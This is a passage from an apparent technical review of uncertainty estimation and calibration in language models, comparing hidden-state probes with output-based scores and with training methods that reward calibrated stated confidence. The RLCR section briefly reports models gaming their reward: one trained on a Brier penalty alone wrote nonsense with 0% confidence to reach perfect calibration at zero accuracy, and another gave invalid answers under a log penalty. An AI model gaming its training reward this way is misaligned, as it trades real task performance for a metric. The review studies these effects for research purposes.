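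The study compared four scores for the candidates: the answer's probability, that probability adjusted for length, P(True) and a probe on the hidden states. The probe ranked more pairs correctly than the other three in all 12 combinations of model and kind of fact. P(True) was always the best score based on outputs, and the probe's average lead over it was 40% in relative terms, equivalent to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The lead was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

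One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. P(True) was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones. But its highest score was 0.465, so if its scores were read as probabilities, every answer would be more likely wrong than right. The 40% gap is in discrimination, and Gekhman and colleagues did not test calibration.

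For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. No practical amount of sampling would reveal such an answer. This matters more for finding correct answers than for judging the model's answers, but the two are related because ranking the right answer first means scoring the model's wrong answers lower.

### Why the gaps differ

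A wrong threshold cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because $K$ depends only on the order of the answers, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change that order. Some other difference between the studies must explain the gap.

| | Villuri and colleagues | Gekhman and colleagues | Orgad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge a supplied conclusion | Rank answers to one factual question | Detect errors in the model's own answers |
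| Largest model | 8B | 9B | 8B |
| Probe tested on | New proof structures | New questions, same kinds of fact | New questions, same dataset |
| Probe's lead | 0.008 to 0.118 in AUROC | 14 to 57%, relative, in $K$ | 0.04 to 0.33 in AUROC |

The models are similar in size, and in every study the probe had labels that the output scores lacked. The wording of the answer options may matter more. P(True) is almost the same measurement as the YES-NO margin, but Gekhman and colleagues had the model reply with "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, and Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters can badly distort the margin. Asking for "correct" or "incorrect" instead might have narrowed the factual gap, though nobody has tested this on the same questions.

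The factual probe may also have partly learned to prefer answers in the dataset's style. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions, using the model's most likely answer as the right example and a wrong answer sampled at a temperature of 2. They kept only right answers that matched the dataset's wording, and later added missing answers in that wording. None of their comparison scores uses the wording alone, and the audit of written conclusions shows why such a control would be useful.

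Tasks also differ in where the needed information comes from. A logic problem contains everything needed to solve it, while a factual question depends on what the model has stored. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference affects how much a model's hidden states reveal about its correctness that another model's states don't. They trained probes to predict a model's correctness either from its own hidden states or from those of another model reading the same question. Across all the questions, the other model's states usually worked about as well, partly because the models tended to get the same questions right.

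The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own states now had a consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. It is harder to infer from outside whether a particular model has stored a fact than whether a problem is difficult, which may explain the larger gap for facts. But the advantage is modest, and these probes used only the model's states from reading the question, so the result is weak evidence about information that appears while the model answers.

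The internal signal can be small even for factual questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether hidden states predict correctness better than features of the prompt and the question's difficulty category. It reports that accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher with hidden states over all questions, but 2.5 points lower among obscure ones.

Changing the prompt can also bring out some apparently hidden knowledge in the outputs. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Inside-Out*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the text the models returned. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. It counted a fact as recalled only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly,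 for example two that ask where a band played its first gig and two that ask which band played its first gig there. By these tests, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall about 25 to 33% of the facts.

Across the models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may often bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through hidden states. Users seldom have the right passage available, and supplying it may require knowing where the answer is. Reasoning doesn't require such a passage, so newer models that reason by default may express more of their stored knowledge than the models in *Inside-Out* did.

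### Larger models and real code

The logic and maze problems are synthetic, and the largest model tested on them has 8 billion parameters. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) uses a similar design with larger models and real programs. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote solutions to programming problems, then judged in one word whether each solution was correct. The table compares how well the probability of "Yes" and a probe predict whether a program passes its tests, measured by AUROC.

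| Test | Qwen3-Coder, "Yes" | Qwen3-Coder, probe | gpt-oss, "Yes" | gpt-oss, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same programming language as in training | 0.759 | 0.878 | 0.696 | 0.859 |
| New programming language | 0.755 | 0.790 | 0.691 | 0.693 |
| Trained on LiveCodeBench, tested on BigCodeBench | 0.650 | 0.656 | 0.648 | 0.575 |
| Trained on BigCodeBench, tested on LiveCodeBench | 0.815 | 0.697 | 0.721 | 0.690 |

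On familiar languages, the probe's lead was far larger than the 0.008 for the 8B model on logic, so the gap doesn't simply close as models grow. Under distribution shift, most of the lead disappeared. With a new benchmark, the probe did about as well as the probability of "Yes" in one test and worse in the other three. The probability of "Yes" needs no training on labelled programs, so a change of language hardly affected it. With a new language, no method was good at ranking different solutions to the same problem, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.64.

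Campos and colleagues also predicted whether the model's own verdict was right, which is closer to what a user wants from an uncertainty estimate. For gpt-oss on LiveCodeBench, the probability of the verdict had an AUROC of 0.569, against 0.829 for the probe. But in one of the test sets, the model accepted 45% of the programs when 80% passed. Its reported accuracy there implies that "Yes" was right about 89% of the time and "No" about 27% of the time. Someone with labelled examples could therefore score every "Yes" high and every "No" low, and get an AUROC of about 0.81 using only the verdict.

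## The argument that text alone cannot be enough

Experiments compare particular methods on particular questions, so a better text-only method could always close any gap they find. Mason and Anand (2026) make a stronger claim in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, offering two theorems to show that someone who sees only a model's text can't reliably tell honest answers from plausible inventions, regardless of the model's size or training.

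### One question in two worlds

The first theorem concerns the probability $\pi(r \mid q)$ that a model gives response $r$ to query $q$. One possible response is to decline, written $\bot$. Mason and Anand call a model honest in a given world, with margin $\epsilon$, if it gives a correct response when the query has a verifiable answer in that world and declines when it has none, in each case with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

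Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In world A the study exists, and an honest model reports its conclusion. In world B there is no such researcher, and an honest model declines. The proof has four steps:

1. The model's behaviour depends only on the query, so it is the same in both worlds.
2. Honesty in world A requires $\pi(\text{correct} \mid q) \ge 1-\epsilon$.
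3. Honesty in world B requires $\pi(\bot \mid q) \ge 1-\epsilon$.
4. No response both answers and declines, so these probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But they add up to at least $2(1-\epsilon)$, which is more than 1 if $\epsilon < 0.5$.

With a margin of 0.1, the model would have to report the conclusion at least 90% of the time and decline at least 90% of the time. The proof is correct, and Mason and Anand also checked it in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

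However, the proof assumes only that the model behaves the same way in both worlds, not that an observer is limited to its text. The same weights and prompt produce the same hidden states and token probabilities whether or not Dr. Yamamoto exists, so white-box access wouldn't distinguish the two worlds either. If the training data in world A included the study, the model's weights might be different, but then its answers could differ too, and the proof would no longer apply. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer hidden states to text.

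Mason and Anand add that the result holds even if the system looks things up, as long as it shows the user only text. This conflicts with their next definition, of a "grounded" model that also reads retrieved documents. They accept that such a model can behave differently in the two worlds. If a search for Dr. Yamamoto finds nothing, the model can decline to answer, and the user can read the refusal.

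The theorem doesn't rule out calibration. Suppose someone asks 1,000 questions like this one, 500 of them about real studies, and the model can't tell which are real. It answers every question and states 50% confidence each time, and its answer is right whenever the study exists. Half of its answers are right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated, although it doesn't show which answers are invented. Under Mason and Anand's definition, this model is dishonest in world B because the definition doesn't take stated probabilities into account.

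### An answer that nobody can check

The second theorem is about training a model that can look things up. A supervisor sees the query and the response, and also learns whether the response is true if checking it costs no more than a budget $B$. Mason and Anand assume that some plausible claim, such as a specific finding by Dr. Yamamoto, costs more than $B$ to check in either world. The argument then runs as follows:

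1. Training changes the model only through what the supervisor observes and the reward that follows from it.
2. The supervisor can't check the claim, so the observation is the same in both worlds.
3. The same observation leads to the same reward, and so to the same expected change in the model's weights.
4. Honesty requires the model to make the claim in world A, where it may be true, and to decline in world B.
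5. Training never distinguishes the worlds, so the model ends up behaving the same way in both and is dishonest in at least one.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that nobody can check the claim. If that assumption holds, nobody can label the claim as right or wrong, and a probe needs such labels as much as a text-only predictor does.

The argument doesn't show that the model must behave the same way in both worlds, because training covers many questions. A model trained on citations the supervisor did check can learn to decline whenever a search finds no trace of the author, and then do the same for Dr. Yamamoto. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the change in the weights also depends on what the model read, including retrieved documents that may differ between the worlds. The Lean proof shows only that the weights change equally in both worlds, and Mason and Anand acknowledge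 that the step from there to identical behavior is informal.

They also limit the theorem to supervision after deployment, when someone has to judge each answer quickly. They exclude the preparation of training data, where annotators can take as long as they need. This is odd for a theorem about learning, and it leaves out the labelled examples that recalibration and outside predictors use. The budget also limits each check separately, so the theorem doesn't cover a supervisor who uses the same total budget to check one answer in a hundred thoroughly and learn from those.

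A text-only observer has less access than a black-box user because it sees only a single response. A black-box user can ask about Dr. Yamamoto ten times and check whether the conclusions agree, though this would still miss consistent errors. Mason and Anand discuss semantic entropy, which works this way, and object that training could eventually teach a model to defeat it, but they didn't test this objection. They also argue that adding more judges can't help, assuming that each judge sees only the previous judge's output and can't ask the model anything.

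Their remedy is for providers to export signals such as the entropy of each token's probability distribution. But the same model given the same query has the same entropy in both of Dr. Yamamoto's worlds. Token entropy doesn't record where a response originated. The supervisor in their formal model of the remedy succeeds because every response comes with such a record, and inventions have a different record from facts.

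They also argue that text is easy to manipulate through training, while entropy is hard to change without affecting correctness. But reinforcement learning from human feedback changed GPT-4's token probabilities and made them less well calibrated. *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* gives a formal result against the claim that text is not enough: in current transformer models, only one sequence of internal states can produce a given sequence of output tokens. This result helps only someone who has the weights and can recompute the states.

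### The experiment behind the theorems

Mason and Anand also put 200 questions to each of four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the questions had answers, including 20 about facts that are true but sound false, such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings. The rest had no answer because they asked about invented people, events or citations, or about things nobody could know.

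| Signal | Access | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Black-box | 0.28–0.36 |
| Length of the response | Black-box | 0.63 |
| Several text features combined | Black-box | At most 0.70 |
| Token entropy | Grey-box | 0.757 |

They take the first row as evidence that models are most confident when they are making up answers. An AUROC this far below 0.5 is still informative, because reversing the score would give 0.64 to 0.72. The inversion also isn't typical of language models. Most other studies have found AUROCs above 0.5 for stated confidence, and on *Confidence Bench* most commercial models tended to state 25% confidence on unknowable questions.

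The choice of target may explain part of the inversion. According to the appendix, these AUROCs measure how well a signal separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not right responses from wrong ones. The models were right 75.8% of the time, counting proper refusals as right, so about 194 of the 800 responses were wrong. Even if all 194 were responses to unanswerable questions, more than half of the 400 responses to those questions were right. A model that is 95% sure an invented syndrome doesn't exist is correct, but its high confidence lowers the AUROC on this target. Entropy has a similar problem because, as Mason and Anand point out, a confident refusal has low entropy, just like a confident fact.

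A second test did measure errors. It used each signal to select a share of the responses for checking, and replaced any that the check found to be fabricated with a refusal. The "random" column shows the expected accuracy if responses are selected at random and checking removes every error it finds.

| Share checked | Random | Length | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% |
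| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% |

Entropy beat length at every budget. However, Mason and Anand balanced the lengths of right and wrong responses within each category, which removed some of the information that length would normally provide. They didn't compare entropy with agreement between repeated answers, the obvious text-only rival, and they didn't report any measure of calibration. The theorem's assumption that nobody can check the answer also doesn't hold in this test, because each selected response is checked.

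Entropy was also misleading for citations. The models wrote invented citations fluently and with low entropy, while real ones, which require specific details, had higher entropy. Checking whether each cited source exists helped, and combining this check with entropy raised accuracy at the 30% budget to 91.8%. The check needs only the text and a bibliographic database.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

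A narrower claim about the limits of outputs has better support. A model may vary its answers because it doesn't know the right one, or because the question has several right answers. Researchers call uncertainty from a lack of knowledge *epistemic* and uncertainty from the question itself *aleatoric*. More training data can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, illustrate the difference with two medical questions. There is one right answer to which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, but several to which drug to take for type 2 diabetes. They write $p^*$ for the true distribution over answers and $p$ for the model's distribution, after grouping answers by meaning, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

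$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y) \ln p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y) \ln p^*(y)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y) \ln \frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The epistemic part, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is 0 only when the model's distribution matches the true one. One of their questions asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. They estimate the true distribution from how often Wikipedia supports each answer, which gives 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. Three hypothetical models show how entropy and epistemic uncertainty can come apart:

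| Model's answers | Entropy | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Elsa 67%, Anna 33% | 0.63 | 0 |
| Elsa 33%, Anna 67% | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Elsa 99%, Anna 1% | 0.06 | 0.89 |

The first two models have the same entropy but different epistemic uncertainty. The third has the lowest entropy and the highest epistemic uncertainty. All three always give a right answer, so calibrated confidence in correctness would be 100% for each. Epistemic uncertainty in this sense is therefore different from the probability of being wrong, and a method can fail to estimate it and still be calibrated.

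If a question has only one right answer $y^*$, the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is $-\ln p(y^*)$. High entropy then guarantees some epistemic uncertainty. For example, if a model's entropy over two answers is at least 0.5, neither answer has a probability above about 0.80, so epistemic uncertainty is at least $-\ln 0.80 \approx 0.22$.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can be confidently wrong. Tomov and colleagues bound how often this happens using the model's average loss $\bar{L}$, the mean of $-\ln p(y^*)$ over many questions. If entropy is below a threshold $\delta$, the model's favourite answer has at least some probability $\gamma$. Among such questions, the probability that the favourite is the right answer is at least

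$$1 - \frac{\bar{L}}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(H \le \delta)}$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, $\gamma$ is about 0.95. If the average loss is 0.3 and 80% of questions fall below the threshold, the bound is about 0.87. The bound holds because each confident error adds at least $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$ to the total loss, so the average can be low only if such errors are rare. The guarantee depends on knowing the average loss, and measuring it requires labelled questions.

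These guarantees disappear when a question can have several right answers. For any distribution $p$ over $K$ answers, the true distribution might be $p$ itself, in which case epistemic uncertainty is 0. Or the only right answer might be the one with the lowest probability under $p$, which is at most $1/K$, so epistemic uncertainty is at least $\ln K$. A score computed from $p$ alone has the same value in both cases.

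This result applies both to a grey-box user who sees every probability and to a black-box user who can repeat the question any number of times. The argument keeps the model fixed and changes the truth, as in the Yamamoto example, so it also applies to any fixed score computed from the hidden states. Tomov and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, and their evidence on hidden states is experimental. The result also concerns only the worst case, so someone with labelled questions could still learn how $p$ usually relates to the truth on questions of that kind.

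### How the scores performed on ambiguous questions

Tomov and colleagues built true distributions for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, again by counting supporting passages in Wikipedia. They tested six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often each score ranked a pair of questions correctly by epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. TriviaQA questions have one right answer.

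| Score | Access | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Grey-box | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | Grey-box | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Linear probe | White-box | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Probe with two layers | White-box | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | Grey-box | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

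Every score did much worse on MAQA and AmbigQA, including those that use hidden states. Tomov and colleagues conclude that hidden states capture nothing beyond the model's distribution over answers. That goes slightly too far, because on MAQA the linear probe beat every output-based score for all six models, by 0.02 to 0.06. The lead is small, though, and the probes were trained with labels. But they read the hidden state before the model began to answer, so they could have missed information that appears later.

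The problem was worse in larger models. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. A small model's answers often vary because it doesn't know the answer, so its entropy indicates ignorance, while a large model's answers are more likely to vary because several are right.

The distributions treated as true are open to question. In Wikipedia, heat, fuel and oxygen appear at similar rates as parts of the fire triangle, but a model that always answers "oxygen" hasn't shown any ignorance. Tomov and colleagues found similar distributions in two other text collections, which makes a counting error less likely but doesn't show that a knowledgeable model should match the counts.

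### Asking again with an answer in the prompt

A user can go beyond the distribution for a single prompt by changing the prompt. Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, put one of the model's earlier answers into the prompt and ask again. A model that knows the answers shouldn't care which one it has just seen, while a model that is guessing may be swayed. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, describe the resulting score. It is the mutual information between successive answers, which measures how much the first answer reveals about the second:

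$$I = \sum_{a,b} Q(a,b) \ln \frac{Q(a,b)}{Q_1(a)\,Q_2(b)}$$

Here $Q(a,b)$ is the probability that the model answers $a$ and then $b$ after seeing $a$, and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the overall probabilities of the first and second answers.

Suppose two models each split their responses evenly between the same two answers. Both have an entropy of 0.69, and no score based only on this original distribution could separate them. When one of the answers is added to the prompt, the first model still chooses evenly, so its $I$ is 0, while the second repeats that answer 90% of the time, so its $I$ is about 0.37. The first result is consistent with a question that has two acceptable answers, and the second with a model that lacks the knowledge to answer.

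The score is a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty if right answers are independent, meaning that one right answer to a question doesn't change which others are right. The true distribution of the pair is then a product $P_1 P_2$, and its divergence from the model's distribution is

$$\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_1 P_2) = I + \text{KL}(Q_1 \,\|\, P_1) + \text{KL}(Q_2 \,\|\, P_2)$$

The last two terms can't be negative, so the total is at least $I$. (Tomov and colleagues measure the divergence in the opposite direction, from the truth to the model.) A large $I$ is therefore evidence of ignorance, but a small $I$ isn't evidence that the model knows the answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer whatever the prompt contains, $I$ is 0 and all of its error is in the other two terms.

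Tomov and colleagues object that the method makes unrealistic assumptions about how models respond to misleading text in the prompt. A model might repeat an answer because it tends to agree with the user. In their tests, the score did about as well as semantic entropy, with 0.69 to 0.90 on TriviaQA, 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA and 0.56 to 0.66 on AmbigQA. The extra prompts avoid the formal limit, but they brought little benefit in these tests.

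Both tests of the method used grey-box access. Tomov and colleagues had the model compute the probability of answers they supplied, which isn't possible through an API that returns log-probabilities only for generated tokens. Sharma and David used GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's latest models didn't return log-probabilities. A text-only user could estimate $Q$ by repeating the question many times after each answer, but ten repeats for each of ten answers would take about 100 requests per question.

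Sharma and David also show that the simpler entropy score may not need probabilities. They measured how uncertainty in GPT-3.5's programs correlated with the share of tests passed, so a more negative correlation is better. On easy problems, the correlation was −0.56 when entropy was computed from token probabilities and −0.51 when every sample counted equally. For mutual information it was only −0.22, which they attribute to the problems being unambiguous. The entropy formula they print doesn't weight each group by its probability, so rare groups can dominate the score, and the results for the two versions of entropy may be closer than they would be with the standard formula.

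### What it takes to separate the two

*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes varying the question and comparing several models as the two main ways to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) takes the first approach. A model clarifies the question in several ways and then answers each version. Disagreement between the answers to different versions indicates ambiguity, and the uncertainty that remains within a version indicates ignorance. This can work with text alone, but only if clarification removes the ambiguity. The request for one part of the fire triangle has three right answers, and any rewording that left only one would give the answer away.

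Developers can also train a model to separate its own lack of knowledge from real variation in the answers. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question, showing it one answer while it predicts the other. If seeing the first answer improves the prediction of the second, the model's prediction without it didn't fully match the true distribution of answers. This resembles the repeated-prompting test, but here training teaches the model to use the first answer when it helps and ignore it otherwise. The paper proves that a model which does this well can detect incorrect responses with high probability.

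The method needs several independent answers per question, which access to hidden states doesn't provide. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives this requirement as the main limitation of its guarantee. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) explains that a model trained on one answer per question can learn only the total uncertainty without further assumptions about the data.

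A weaker version of the same requirement applies to predicting errors. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that adding an ambiguity signal to an uncertainty score improves error prediction for every model and dataset tested, with an AUROC of up to 0.904 on TriviaQA. The predictors that infer ambiguity need training questions labelled as ambiguous or not.

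*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* uses a much larger model in place of the missing answers. Where the larger model is confident and the smaller one isn't, the smaller one probably lacks knowledge. Linear probes on the smaller model's hidden states accurately predicted where the larger model would be more confident, and probes trained on one kind of text worked on others. This is the most direct evidence that hidden states help separate ignorance from ambiguity, but the paper covers only single tokens in running text and treats the larger model's confidence as the truth.

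## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Despite these arguments, a developer can train a model to write calibrated confidence scores. Whether the training works depends first on what it rewards.

### Why a reward for correct answers is not enough

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question many times, a program checks each answer against an answer key, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. In the standard scheme, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that a lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" earns as little as a mistake, so the model never loses by guessing. Stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so a model that always states 100% earns as much as a calibrated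 model that gives the same answers.

Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier penalty. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The average penalty is then

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and $(q-p)^2$ is 0 only when $q = p$, so the model minimises its average penalty by stating the true probability. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

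The penalty would be a bad reward by itself. Even if a model states its true probability $p$ of being right, its average penalty is $p(1-p)$. This is 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a model could avoid the penalty by writing nonsense with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, it did this, reaching perfect calibration with an accuracy of 0. With the reward for correctness included, a model that states its true probability gets an average reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

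Some other penalties lack this property. A logarithmic penalty, $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is also lowest on average at $q = p$. But the expected reward at $q = p$ is then $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of 0, which is better than the model can expect from an answer less than about 65% likely to be right. On a toy task with five options, a model trained this way gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. This did not happen on real questions, though accuracy was slightly lower than with the Brier penalty.

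The proof describes the best possible behaviour on the training questions. It doesn't show that training will produce that behaviour, or that the behaviour will carry over to other questions.

### What the Brier reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs to draw on. In two thirds of the questions, they left out one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. After each answer, the model analyzed what might be wrong with it and then stated its confidence. The table compares this method with four alternatives, on HotpotQA and on average over six datasets the model had not trained on.

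| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, new datasets | AUROC, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, scored by a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Same, scored by a probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

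The second model in the third row is a separate predictor, trained on labelled examples, that takes the question and the response as input. On HotpotQA it did almost as well as RLCR, so a text-only user with enough labels could have got most of the improvement without retraining the answering model. On a separate set of mathematics problems, it had the same ECE as RLCR (0.10) and a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR's advantage was clearer on new datasets, particularly in AUROC. The probe is a weak baseline here because it used the last layer, and Xi and colleagues found that layers close to the output did worse on unfamiliar questions.

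The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the model trained only for correctness was asked to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

The averages over new datasets hide large differences between datasets. The last column below gives the Brier score the model would get on each dataset by always stating its average accuracy there as its confidence for every answer.

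| Dataset | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR | Brier, RLCR | Brier of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GPQA (science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
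| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The model trained only for correctness stated close to 100% confidence on every dataset, which happens to suit CommonsenseQA. RLCR did much better on most of the others, but it clearly beat the constant only on TriviaQA. RLCR's stated confidence is still useful to someone who has no labelled questions from which to compute that constant, but it varies too little with the kind of question. The ECEs imply that its average confidence was at most 46% on SimpleQA and at least 61% on CommonsenseQA. If the model was overconfident throughout SimpleQA and underconfident throughout CommonsenseQA, its average confidence rose by only 15 points from SimpleQA to CommonsenseQA, while its accuracy rose by 79.

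The gain also depends on the model. On HotpotQA, OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 0.09 after the same training, compared with 0.38 after training for correctness alone. For Qwen3-8B, the reduction was only from 0.36 to 0.23. When Xi and colleagues tried a similar reward on Qwen3-14B, its average stated confidence stayed between 91 and 93% for 437 training steps. They did little tuning, so this is weak evidence against the method. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning favours some attempts over others, and a model that nearly always states a confidence in the nineties produces few alternatives to favour. A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the combined reward and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

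### Confidence after the answer, or a warning before it

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. This is equivalent to the RLCR reward, since $1 - (1-q)^2 = 2q - q^2$. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating 35.8% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model had learned to do more than lower its confidence.

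They also compared the trained model with simpler methods on five factual datasets. Its ECE was 0.036, compared with 0.166 for the better of two kinds of temperature scaling. Fine-tuning the model to copy confidence labels gave an ECE of 0.204 at best and made its answers less accurate. But the comparison omits Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which usually bring ECE close to 0 when the labelled questions resemble the test questions. A more informative result is that the share of wrong answers with more than 50% confidence fell from 88.5% to 3.2%.

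A confidence score at the end comes too late to change the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore trained another version to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was uncertain, so that a system could look up evidence at that point. The rewards were as follows:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No marker | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| Marker | 3.5 | 0 |

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the model scores $5p - 2(1-p) = 7p - 2$ on average without the marker and $3.5p$ with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher average score when $p$ is below about 0.57. A model that learned this perfectly would reveal only whether its chance of being right is above or below 57%.

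Across six factual datasets, the share of wrong answers accompanied by an uncertainty marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, partly because the trained model almost always ended its responses with a final answer in the required form, while the original model did so only 59% of the time.

### Teaching a model its own probe's scores

Xi and colleagues used hidden states to produce the training examples but not to produce the confidence a user sees. Their method has five steps:

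1. The reasoning model answers each TriviaQA training question 20 times and states a confidence each time.
2. A probe, trained on labelled answers, scores every response from its hidden state.
3. The researchers replace the stated number with the probe's score, including where it appears in the reasoning.
4. A second model rejects responses whose wording no longer fits the number, such as "definitely" next to 35%.
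5. They fine-tune the base version of the model, which has not yet had training as an assistant, on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

In one example, the model was asked which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. It answered York with 85% confidence, but the right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 66%, so the training example is "York, 66". The example keeps the wrong answer because the aim is to teach the model how confident to be, not to correct its facts.

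After this training, the ECE of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA fell from 0.178 to 0.024. Its average ECE on three unfamiliar sets of factual questions fell from 0.542 to 0.113. A similar model fine-tuned on responses with the original numbers still had an ECE of 0.522 on the unfamiliar sets, so the new numbers account for almost all of the improvement.

To test whether the numbers had to come from hidden states, the researchers repeated the procedure with two other targets. These were observed accuracy, the share of the model's answers to the question that were right, and answer frequency, the share that agreed with the answer in the example. They also trained the model with ConfTuner, an existing method that applies a Brier loss to the final confidence number and uses only right-or-wrong labels.

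| Source of the training target | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, unfamiliar sets | AUROC, unfamiliar sets | Brier, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Answer frequency | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| Probe, for each response | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Probe, averaged over the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |
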